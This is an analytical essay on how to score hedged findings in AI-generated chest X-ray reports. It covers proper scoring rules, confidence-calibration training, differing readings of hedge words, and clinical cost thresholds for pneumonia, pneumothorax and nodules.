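The hedge is the best of the four choices when the generator's belief is between 0.625 and 0.875. Above that range, asserting the finding is best. Silence is best between 0.25 and 0.625, and denial is best below 0.25. (This calculation isn't in the paper.) By the same reasoning, a weak hedge such as "less likely", read as 0.25, would be best between 0.125 and 0.375. But a hedge read as 0.5 would get no credit, the same as silence. That is awkward if "possible" really means even odds, because the hedge is more useful to a doctor than silence.

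One of Schwartz and colleagues' examples falls in the range where a hedge would score highest. The radiologist wrote that thickening of the lining of the lung "may be due to a small pleural effusion", and the image models estimated the probability of an effusion at 0.80. RadRef scored the sentence as a plain assertion, which gives 0.05 before weighting. Scored as a hedge at 0.75, it would have received nearly 0.09.

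Weighting credit by the probability a hedge conveys might not change final scores much. RadRef gives extra weight to findings relevant to the reason for the examination and less weight to findings for which the image models' output is uncertain. Relevance aside, a finding with a belief of 0.7 counts about a quarter as much as one with a belief of 1, if the free descriptions seldom mention it. The final step also divides by the highest score attainable for the radiograph, which would have to account for hedges too.

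A variant called "+robust" softens the forecasts by treating assertions as 0.85 and denials as 0.15. An assertion then raises the expected score when the belief exceeds 0.675, and the worst penalty for a false assertion falls from 0.75 to 0.47. This sensibly allows for plain statements sometimes being wrong, but it doesn't help with hedging, because "effusion" and "possible effusion" both become 0.85.

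On 200 reports whose errors six radiologists had counted, RadRef's ranking of two reports for the same image matched the radiologists' counts 73.1% of the time, excluding ties. GREEN scored 73.9% and CheXbert F1 59.3%. The robust variant scored 70.1%, but it changes several other settings, so the softer forecasts may not be the reason for the drop. Schwartz and colleagues also tried F1 against the image models' answers, which scored 50.9%, compared with 68.6% for RadRef on the same list of findings. That gap overstates the benefit of the Brier rule, because the F1 version also lacked the weights and the free descriptions. None of these tests evaluated hedged findings separately.

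The larger worry is that RadRef treats the models' beliefs about the image as truth, though Schwartz and colleagues state that these beliefs are not necessarily calibrated. If the models assign 90% to a finding that is present 60% of the time, an assertion scores 0.15 when it should score -0.15, and the generator learns to repeat the models' errors. In a set of 500 studies, 23.4% of the radiologists' reports scored below zero, the score of an empty report. Some of those reports may have been poor, but nobody checked them, and mistaken beliefs are at least as likely an explanation.

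Recalibration can help when labels are available. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) tested an automatic judge that assigns a probability to each sentence in a report. The judge's calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency, was 0.1235 on a held-out set. Isotonic calibration, which adjusts the probabilities without changing their order, reduced it to 0.0077. RadRef's "+calibration" variant is a weaker remedy. It evens out the image model's estimates across findings where they run high or low, without comparing them with labels.

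### Training a generator to state its confidence

A proper scoring rule can also be a training reward. In *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) used the logarithmic rule to train a report generator, ConRad, to state its confidence in its reports. They started from the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma model, which wrote the findings and then gave a confidence from 0 to 10, either for the whole report or for each sentence, depending on the version.

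For whole reports, the truth was the report's GREEN score, s, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many findings match the reference and how many significant errors there are. With the confidence rescaled to q, the reward was:

reward = 100 × [s × log(q) + (1 − s) × log(1 − q)]

This is the logarithmic rule with a soft target, and its expected value is highest when q equals the expected GREEN score. For single sentences, the target was 1 if the reference supported the sentence and 0 if not. The researchers kept the confidence slightly above 0 and below 1 to avoid infinite penalties. They applied the training signal only to the confidence number, so the generator couldn't raise its reward by writing safer reports.

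| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, whole reports | 0.642 | 0.106 |
| Correlation of confidence with GREEN, whole reports | 0.136 | 0.431 |
| Report quality (GREEN), whole-report version | 0.257 | 0.252 |
| Calibration error, sentences | 0.438 | 0.239 |
| Area under the ROC curve, sentences | 0.558 | 0.633 |
| Report quality (GREEN), sentence version | 0.268 | 0.262 |

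Training barely changed the quality of the reports. Asking the model to state its confidence may have lowered their quality, since the same model scored 0.283 when it only had to write the report. The researchers attribute this to the unfamiliar format.

The fall in calibration error is large but easy to overrate. The average report scored about 0.25, so a generator that answered "3" every time would have a calibration error of about 0.05, half of ConRad's, even though its answers would not help a doctor distinguish good reports from bad ones. Similarly, in the invented test set, giving every patient a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but has more than twice the Brier loss of A, which is slightly miscalibrated. The correlation is therefore more informative for whole reports, and 0.431 is a real but modest improvement.

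The sentence ratings are harder to rely on. The reference supported 42% of all the sentences, 56% of those with a confidence of 8 or more, and 64% of those with a 10. Support therefore rose with confidence, but more than a third of the sentences rated 10 were still wrong, and only 53 of 6,317 sentences received that rating. Deleting the less confident sentences would also remove much of the reports' content. Keeping only the 10s lowered the GREEN score from 0.262 to 0.097, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging doubtful sentences for review instead of deleting them.

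Three raters also judged 50 reports sentence by sentence. The correlation between ConRad's confidence and their average rating was 0.268, up from 0.069 before training. The sample is small, but this is some evidence that the confidence reflects more than the quirks of GREEN, the metric that supplied the reward. On chest X-rays from a dataset not used in training, ConRad's calibration error fell from 0.310 to 0.034.

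### Whose "possible"?

Readers disagree about what hedging phrases mean, which is the most serious objection to probability-weighted credit. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) scores hedged answers by the average of people's readings, and acknowledges that this average is a suboptimal ground truth because those readings vary.

The Brier rule can at least account for disagreement between readers. If readers take a phrase to mean different probabilities, their average loss is the loss at the mean probability plus the variance of their readings. For the curve that Wang and colleagues suggest for "maybe", Beta(2,2), the variance is 0.05, so the loss for each hedge is 0.30 instead of 0.25. A's loss rises from 0.09 to 0.10, D's from 0.22 to 0.26, and B's from 0.12 to 0.14, which is level with C's. A vague word is therefore penalized slightly more than a precise one,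 as it probably should be. Wang and colleagues produce this effect by sampling from the curves when they compute Brier scores.

A developer can also game the mapping, most easily by fitting it to the generator's own record. If D's developer shows that "possible" in D's reports means 15%, and the scorer accepts this, D's loss falls to 0.122 even though its reports haven't changed. A doctor who moves between hospitals will still read "possible" as roughly even odds. The mapping should therefore come from readers and stay fixed across systems. Fitting it to each generator instead measures how much a reader could learn after long experience with that system.

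Generators do not always use hedges as radiologists do. In *UR²-MLLM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that after fine-tuning, their generator wrote "possible" 1.89 times per thousand words, compared with 0.41 for radiologists. If a generator uses a word more than four times as often, the word may well not convey the same probability.

Language models can be calibrated when they define hedging phrases themselves, but readers may understand those phrases differently. In Wang and colleagues' tests on science questions, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.11 when it chose from phrases whose meanings it had set itself, and 0.20 when the meanings came from a survey of people. The models tested are now old, but the gap shows why scoring should use the meanings readers give to hedges.

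In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) extend this idea without a phrase table. A reader gets the whole text and answers a question about it with probabilities, which are scored with the logarithmic rule. They used this method to train Llama 2 7B on general questions, with simulated readers instead of people. For radiology, the question might be "Does this patient have consolidation?" This would handle wording that a table can't, such as "atelectasis or pneumonia", because the reader can divide the probability between the two. But calibration then holds only for that reader, and a language model simulating a doctor may interpret a report differently than a doctor would.

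*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) treats hedging words, numerical confidence and declining to answer as three separate ways for a model to express doubt, and criticises earlier work for conflating the first two. ConRad's number means something different from "possible". A "3" for a whole report is a prediction of its GREEN score, not the chance of any disease. For a single sentence, the number is the chance that the reference report supports it, and the sentence may itself contain a hedge. It isn't clear how a doctor should interpret "possible consolidation, confidence 9 out of 10".

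A developer could turn the numbers back into words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this for general questions, choosing hedges from a table based on a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. A radiology version would need a table based on how doctors interpret hedges in reports, and a number for each finding rather than each sentence. ConRad's results suggest that the number would be harder to get than the table, since its confidence was much less reliable for single sentences than for whole reports.

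## What missed and false findings cost the patient

The Brier rule penalizes a generator equally for denying consolidation that is present and for asserting consolidation that is absent, but the two errors don't harm patients equally. Untreated pneumonia can kill, while most people who take an unneeded course of antibiotics come to little harm. Medicine has a standard way to account for that difference when making decisions, and under it hedged findings have a use that neither yes-or-no rule can represent.

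### When treatment is worth the risk

Suppose a doctor has only two choices, to treat a patient for consolidation or to leave the patient alone. Let p be the probability of consolidation, N the harm of needless treatment and M the harm of a miss, both in the same units. Then:

expected harm of treating = (1 − p) × N

expected harm of leaving alone = p × M

Treating is better when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as:

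p > N / (N + M)

The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating a patient does less expected harm than not treating. If a miss is ten times as harmful as needless treatment, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is twenty times as harmful, the threshold is about 5%.

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the same formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is what a sick patient gains from treatment and H is what a healthy one loses. They argue that the calculation should include the patient's own values. A patient who minds side effects twice as much as the doctor assumed would have a threshold of 17% instead of 9%. They admit that few clinicians use the model, partly because its thresholds seem implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

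If a doctor can only treat or not treat, two classes, positive and negative, are enough. If "possible" means a 50% chance and the treatment threshold is 9%, "possible consolidation" should lead to treatment, and a scorer would be right to count it as positive. For a finding with a treatment threshold above 50%, "possible" should count as negative.

### Room for another test

Besides treating or withholding treatment, doctors can usually order a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold and treat without further tests above the "test-treatment" threshold. Between them, the doctor should test and base the decision on the result. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

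The invented test set needs some assumed costs before this can be applied to it. Let needless treatment cost 1, a missed consolidation 10, and a follow-up scan 0.4. Assume also that the scan always settles the question. Scanning beats leaving alone when 10p is more than 0.4, and beats treating when 1 − p is more than 0.4:

| Chance of consolidation | Best action | Expected cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
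| Below 4% | Leave alone | 10p |
| 4% to 60% | Scan, then decide | 0.4 |
| Above 60% | Treat | 1 − p |

Generator A's reports fit these zones. They assert consolidation where the chance of it is 90%, hedge where the chance is 50% and deny it where the chance is 3.3%. A scorer with two classes has to count the hedged reports as either positive or negative, which turns "scan this patient" into either "treat" or "leave alone".

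The scan saves the most when the probability of the finding is 9%, where treating and leaving alone are equally bad. Each costs 0.91 and the scan costs 0.4, so scanning saves 0.51. At 50%, the next best action is treating, which costs 0.5, so scanning saves only 0.1. With these costs, a hedge helps most when the finding is unlikely but too dangerous to dismiss.

### What the four generators cost

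Suppose doctors treat every patient whose report asserts consolidation, scan everyone whose report hedges, and leave the rest alone:

| Generator | Needless treatments | Scans | Misses | Total cost, miss = 10 | Total cost, miss = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hedges where the odds are even) | 2 | 20 | 2 | 30 | 50 |
| B (hedges instead of asserting) | 0 | 40 | 2 | 36 | 56 |
| C (asserts instead of hedging) | 12 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 52 |
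| D (hedges instead of denying) | 2 | 80 | 0 | 34 | 34 |

If a miss counts as 10 units of harm, A does the least harm, but not by much. A and C would tie if the scan counted as 0.5 units instead of 0.4.

With the harm of a miss set at 20, D leads to far less harm than the others, so the heavy hedging that most of the scoring rules penalize becomes the best policy. The difference comes from the 60 patients in whom A denies consolidation. Two of them (3.3%) have it, and doubling the harm of a miss lowers the testing threshold from 4% to 2%, so these patients are now worth scanning. D overtakes A once the harm of a miss exceeds 12.

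This result favors D less than it seems to. Scanning all 100 patients without reading any report would cost 40, so D's reports save only 6. D also has the lower cost only because doctors don't scan the patients for whom A denies the finding. A doctor who knew that A's denials are wrong 3.3% of the time, and who feared a miss that much, could scan those patients too and bring A's cost down to 34, the same as D's. A doctor reading D's reports can't choose to leave the low-risk patients unscanned, because the reports don't distinguish patients with a 50% chance of having the finding from those with a 3.3% chance.

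### If doctors don't scan

These totals assume that a hedge always leads to a scan. The ranking is very sensitive to that. Here are the totals with a miss at 10 and other responses to a hedge:

| Response to a hedged finding | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan every patient | 30 | 36 | 32 | 34 |
| Scan nine in ten, forget the tenth | 39 | 62 | 32 | 43 |
| Treat every patient without a scan | 32 | 32 | 32 | 70 |
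| Do nothing | 122 | 300 | 32 | 122 |

The generators' ranking in the third row matches their F1 ranking under uncertain-as-positive, and the ranking in the fourth row matches the one under uncertain-as-negative. Each rule therefore amounts to a testable claim about doctors, either that they treat patients based on a hedged finding or that they ignore it.

The second row shows that if doctors forget as few as 3% of the hedged findings, C's blunt assertions do less harm than A's hedging. A scan that misses some consolidation has much the same effect.

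Actual follow-up rates are well below nine in ten. McCoubrie cites studies in which referring doctors didn't act on 20% to 50% of radiologists' recommendations. In *Pediatric chest radiograph interpretation in a real-life setting*, radiologists recommended a further step, such as a CT scan, a repeat film or a specialist visit, for 53 children after reading their chest X-rays, and only 23 (43%) got it.

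Hedged reports prompt some scans. *Factors contributing to uncertainty in paediatric abdominal ultrasound reports* compared 210 children whose emergency ultrasound reports were uncertain with 796 whose reports were certain. Doctors ordered a CT scan for 31.0% of the first group and 2.5% of the second. The groups weren't alike, since trainees had done about two thirds of the examinations with uncertain reports and under a third of the others, but the difference in CT rates is too large to dismiss. Still, more than two thirds of the children with uncertain reports had no CT.

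Doctors may also stop responding to warnings that come too often. McCoubrie calls this "The Radiologist Who Cried Wolf" and mentions a study in which 46% of emergency reports contained something that American guidance would flag for an alert. The worry is reasonable, but McCoubrie is writing about alerts and doesn't measure how doctors respond to hedged wording. With a miss at 20, D loses its lead over A if doctors ignore more than about 8% of D's hedges while following up all of A's.

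Scanning capacity is another limit. Suppose a hospital can scan only 30 of the 100 patients. A's reports lead to 20 scans, so A is unaffected. D's reports would lead to 80, and since they don't show which patients need a scan most, the hospital can do no better than choose at random. If a miss counts as 20, the harm from A's reports stays at 50, while the harm from D's rises from 34 to 164 if doctors treat none of the unscanned patients, and to about 57 if they treat them all.

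Some hospitals already come close to D's pattern. In *Automated identification of pneumonia in chest radiograph reports in critically ill patients*, Liu, Clark and colleagues (2013) had physicians classify 2,466 intensive care reports for pneumonia. The physicians judged 6.5% positive and 41.7% "possible". No unit could order a CT scan after four in ten chest films, so most of those hedges must lead to something other than a CT scan.

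### Pneumonia

The most direct evidence on what follows a hedged chest X-ray report comes from nursing homes. Brown, Sloane and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation and Management of the Nursing Home Resident With Respiratory Symptoms*, audited the records of 226 residents of 31 homes in North Carolina. They sorted the reports by how likely each made pneumonia sound and checked who received antibiotics:

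| Likelihood of pneumonia in the report | Patients | Given antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 118 | 40 (34%) |
| Ambiguous ("cannot exclude", "atelectasis or pneumonia") | 41 | 29 (71%) |
| High | 67 | 52 (78%) |

An ambiguous report raised prescribing about five sixths of the way from the low group's level to the high group's. Scoring uncertain findings as positive therefore comes close to describing what these doctors did.

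Only 22 of the 67 "high" reports stated a diagnosis of pneumonia outright. The others used phrases such as "suspicious for pneumonia", or described an infiltrate (a patch of abnormal density in the lung) without naming a cause, so the table compares weak hedges with a mixture of strong hedges and plain statements. Brown and colleagues also didn't establish which patients had pneumonia, so the study can't show whether it was right to treat patients on the basis of a hedged report. They suspect that it often wasn't, and they want doctors in nursing homes to rely more on symptoms and less on poor portable films.

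Doctors already consider more than the report when deciding treatment. None of the 15 residents who went untreated despite a "high" report had a fever, a cough or any other specific sign that would have justified antibiotics. In French general practice, 79 of 115 patients with a negative X-ray still got antibiotics, according to ContagionLive's *Despite a Negative Chest X-Ray, Majority of Patients Prescribed Antibiotics for Pneumonia*. A table of patient harms built as if the report decided the treatment therefore exaggerates the effect of the report's wording.

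Setting a threshold for pneumonia requires estimates of the harm from both missed and false findings. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* (Gupta, Flanders and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17,290 patients whom Michigan hospitals had treated for pneumonia. Of these, 2,079 (12.0%) didn't meet a validated definition of pneumonia, mostly because their chest imaging didn't support the diagnosis. Among those 2,079, doctors recorded antibiotic side effects in 2.1% of patients who took a full course and 0.4% of those who stopped within three days. Deaths and readmissions were about the same in both groups. The 0.4% represents a single patient, so the difference is very uncertain. The count also leaves out antibiotic resistance and the harm to patients whose heart failure or cancer went unrecognised because doctors thought they had pneumonia.

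The best numbers on missed findings come from US veterans' hospitals. CIDRAP's *VA study finds diagnostic uncertainty is common with pneumonia* describes an analysis of nearly 2.4 million admissions. Among patients discharged with a pneumonia diagnosis, 14.4% of those who hadn't been diagnosed on arrival died within 30 days, against 10.6% of those who had. The patients diagnosed later were also sicker, and only 22% of them got their antibiotics late, so the missed diagnosis probably accounts for only part of the difference.

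The treatment threshold depends heavily on how much worse a death is considered than a side effect. Taken at face value, the two gaps mean that needless treatment raises the rate of side effects by 1.7 percentage points and a miss raises the death rate by 3.8 points. The threshold would then be 31% if a death counted the same as a drug reaction, 4% if it counted ten times as much, and 0.4% if it counted a hundred times as much. Nearly everyone would choose one of the lower figures, so for an adult sick enough to be in hospital, "possible pneumonia" is probably enough to justify treatment or at least another test. These inputs are too rough to support a more exact conclusion.

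The risk is lower for children with milder illness. *Interpretation of Antibiotic Trials in Pediatric Pneumonia* followed 252 children who met the entry criteria for an antibiotic trial but had no pneumonia on their X-ray and were sent home without antibiotics. Five of them (2.0%) were diagnosed with pneumonia in the next two weeks. In a larger study summarised by the University of Maryland, about 1 in 370 children with a normal first film had pneumonia on a later one, although only 240 of the 9,957 had a second film within 14 days. Because the risk is this low and parents can bring a child back if the illness gets worse, a generator that wrote "pneumonia cannot be excluded" on every clear film would mostly lead to needless prescriptions.

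### Pneumothorax

Needless treatment for pneumothorax usually means a chest drain, a tube that a doctor pushes between the ribs. *Chest Drain Size* reports a British audit of 1,394 insertions in which 0.6% punctured an organ, 0.1% ended in death, and pain was common. An older review, *Occult pneumothorax, revisited*, gives a major complication rate as high as 22%. In *Inserting With Care*, Jones, Chah and colleagues (2026) warn that reported rates vary widely and that some studies overstate minor events.

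Doctors sometimes put chest drains into patients who have no pneumothorax. *A Case of Pseudo-pneumothorax with Complications* (Niazi, Minko and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient who coughed up blood and had a cardiac arrest after this happened. Skin folds, bed sheets and clothing can look like the edge of a collapsed lung on an X-ray. One case can't show how often such harm occurs, but a false "pneumothorax" in a report can cause it, and "possible pneumothorax, suggest repeat film" might prevent it.

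The harm of a miss depends heavily on the patient. *Comparison of Observation Alone Versus Interventional Procedures in Hemodynamically Stable Patients* describes a trial in 316 people aged 14 to 50 with a first partial lung collapse (pneumothorax) not caused by injury. The collapses were moderate or large, yet only 25 (15%) of the 162 patients whom doctors simply observed needed a procedure, and the observed group had fewer serious adverse events. Unlike someone with a missed pneumothorax, these patients knew their diagnosis and had doctors monitoring them. Even so, a small pneumothorax that goes unmentioned in a healthy young adult's report is unlikely to be disastrous.

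Missing a small pneumothorax might be dangerous for a patient on a ventilator, because the machine pushes air into the lungs under pressure and can turn a small leak into a tension pneumothorax. The *OPTICC* trial compared observation with immediate drainage in ventilated trauma patients with an occult pneumothorax, one that shows on a CT scan but not on an ordinary X-ray. A quarter of the observed patients later needed a drain, and 6% of them needed it urgently. According to its abstract, respiratory distress occurred in 38% of the 75 observed patients and 25% of the 67 drained at once, but the trial was too small to show whether that difference was real (p = 0.14).

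Even for ventilated patients with a proven pneumothorax, it is unclear whether to drain or wait, but doctors need to know that it might be there. *Occult pneumothorax, revisited* allows observation only if the team remains aware of the pneumothorax. A hedged sentence in the report can give them that awareness, which "no pneumothorax" would remove.

Some evidence suggests that AI reports miss these cases. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) tested whether drafts from a report generator running in a hospital network could be used to flag unexpected pneumothoraces, without showing the flags to clinicians. Of 97,651 radiographs, 33 had an unexpected pneumothorax that led the radiologist to notify the clinical team, and the system flagged 24 of them. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist described the pneumothorax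 as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain", and the draft reported no significant pneumothorax.

"Small" isn't a hedge, and eight cases are few. But a scorer that treated uncertain findings as negative in both texts would give the draft a true negative for every "suspected" pneumothorax in that group, even though a radiologist had thought each one worth contacting the team about. A scorer that counted hedges as positive would mark those drafts as misses.

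### A small nodule

A lung nodule is a small rounded spot that is usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer. Doctors don't treat a nodule on the basis of a chest X-ray alone, however certain the report is. Whether the report says "nodule" or "possible nodule", the usual next step is a CT scan or a look at older films. The two wordings should therefore have the same effect on the patient's care, which makes nodules the finding best suited to scoring uncertain mentions as positive.

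In practice they may not have the same effect. Harvey, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Correlation of the Strength of Recommendations for Additional Imaging to Adherence Rate*, searched 29,138 outpatient chest X-ray reports from one hospital and found 1,316 that recommended a chest CT. Some recommendations were absolute, and others left the decision to the referring doctor's judgment:

| Wording of the recommendation | Reports | CT within 90 days |
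|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 797 | 67.8% |
| Conditional | 519 | 45.8% |

If the softer wording caused the whole gap, about 114 patients didn't get a scan within that time because of it. Among the patients who were scanned, the rate of important findings didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the softly worded cases weren't clearly less serious. However, the difference in cancers came fairly close to significance (p = 0.08), and nobody knows what the missing scans would have shown.

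The study covers every abnormality that prompted a CT recommendation, not just nodules, and it classified the wording of the recommendation, not of the finding. A report can contain both "possible nodule" and a firm recommendation for CT. This may be the best combination available, because it conveys the uncertainty about the finding and makes the next step clear. All the scoring conventions compared so far would give the nodule the same score if the report contained "possible nodule" with no recommendation.

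Imaging Technology News (2014) quotes Harvey as saying that the predicted cancer risk from the radiation of one chest CT is "orders of magnitude less" than the potential benefit. That is an expert's judgment about patients whom a radiologist had already chosen for a scan. It wouldn't apply to a generator that wrote "possible nodule" for every patient, since most of them would have nothing to gain from a CT.

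### A separate rule for each finding

If the stakes differ so much, a scorer could decide how to count hedges separately for each finding. It would estimate a threshold for the finding and count hedges as positive if the typical hedge lies above it, and as negative otherwise. Irvin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training classifiers, but they based it on accuracy rather than harm. CRIMSON and RadMatch already factor a finding's seriousness into the score.

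The choice is easy for nodules and defensible for pneumonia in hospitalised adults, but pneumothorax shows the problem with using one rule for each finding. Suppose a miss is twenty times as harmful as a needless drain for a ventilated patient, but only half as harmful for a healthy 20-year-old. These ratios are invented, though the trials suggest a difference in that direction. The thresholds are then 5% and 67%, so a "possible pneumothorax" with a 50% probability should count as positive for the ventilated patient and negative for the 20-year-old. A single rule would be wrong for one of them, and most test sets don't record who was on a ventilator.

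A rule for each finding would still treat "most likely pneumonia" and "less likely pneumonia" the same, although they would fall on opposite sides of a 30% threshold.

Choosing a mapping for each finding would also make scores harder to compare. Two possible mappings for each of 14 findings make 16,384 combinations, and just two of them were enough to cause confusion over the MAIRA-1 scores. Developers who chose the mapping after seeing their results could take whichever gave the higher F1 on each finding. The gain might be small, but the gap between two competing systems is often small too. On the four findings for which Jain and colleagues' radiologist labels allow the calculation, the average F1 is 0.47 when hedges count as negative, 0.54 when they count as positive, and 0.55 with the better rule for each finding.

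A fixed list of mappings, agreed before scoring begins, would deal with that. Someone would still have to justify each threshold, and for most findings on the CheXpert list the evidence is unlikely to be better than it is for pneumonia. At present such a list would mostly record expert opinion.

### Net benefit across thresholds

Decision curve analysis, a common way to evaluate medical prediction models, avoids choosing one threshold by reporting results at many. Its measure is net benefit, which for a threshold t is:

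net benefit = TP − FP × t / (1 − t)

Researchers usually divide net benefit by the number of patients, but the totals for 100 patients are easier to read here. The weight on false positives comes from the treatment threshold. A doctor who treats at a 9% probability of disease in effect considers a miss ten times worse than a needless treatment, so each false positive is weighted at about one tenth (0.09 / 0.91). A net benefit of 25 is worth as much as finding 25 real cases with no false alarms.

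To apply this to reports, the scorer reads each phrase as a probability and counts the finding as positive if that probability exceeds the threshold. With "possible" at 50%, hedges count as positive at every threshold below 50% and as negative at every threshold above it:

| Generator | t = 2% | t = 4% | t = 20% | t = 60% | t = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27.8 | 27.5 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
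| B | 27.8 | 27.5 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 27.8 | 27.5 | 25.0 | 10.0 | −20.0 |
| D | 28.6 | 27.1 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Acting on every patient | 28.6 | 27.1 | 12.5 | −75.0 | −250.0 |

A always does at least as well as B and C. D does better than A only when the threshold is below about 3%, and at those thresholds D does no better than acting on every patient without looking at the image.

Which yes-or-no convention fits depends on how certain a doctor must be before acting. Counting an uncertain finding as positive suits a cheap or safe action, such as a repeat film, that a doctor would take on a modest suspicion, while counting it as negative suits a risky one, such as a chest drain, that requires near certainty.

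This also recovers the middle zone. In the cost example, a doctor scans or treats above 4% and treats without a scan above 60%. Leaving all 100 patients alone would cost 300. A little algebra then gives the total for each generator:

total cost = 300 − 9.6 × (net benefit at 4%) − 0.4 × (net benefit at 60%)

The 9.6 is what a scan saves a patient with consolidation (10 − 0.4), and the 0.4 is what that patient saves by going straight to treatment. For A, the total is 300 − 264 − 6 = 30, as before, and the other three totals also match. A scorer can represent "scan this patient" only by using both mappings and weighting them by these savings.

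Calculating net benefit requires knowing which patients really have the finding, so it has to use image truth or later outcomes rather than a hedged reference report. Net benefit also depends on how common the finding is. Consolidation is much rarer in an ordinary hospital than in the invented test set, so far more patients without it could receive false alarms, and a generator that hedged freely would have a lower net benefit at almost every threshold.
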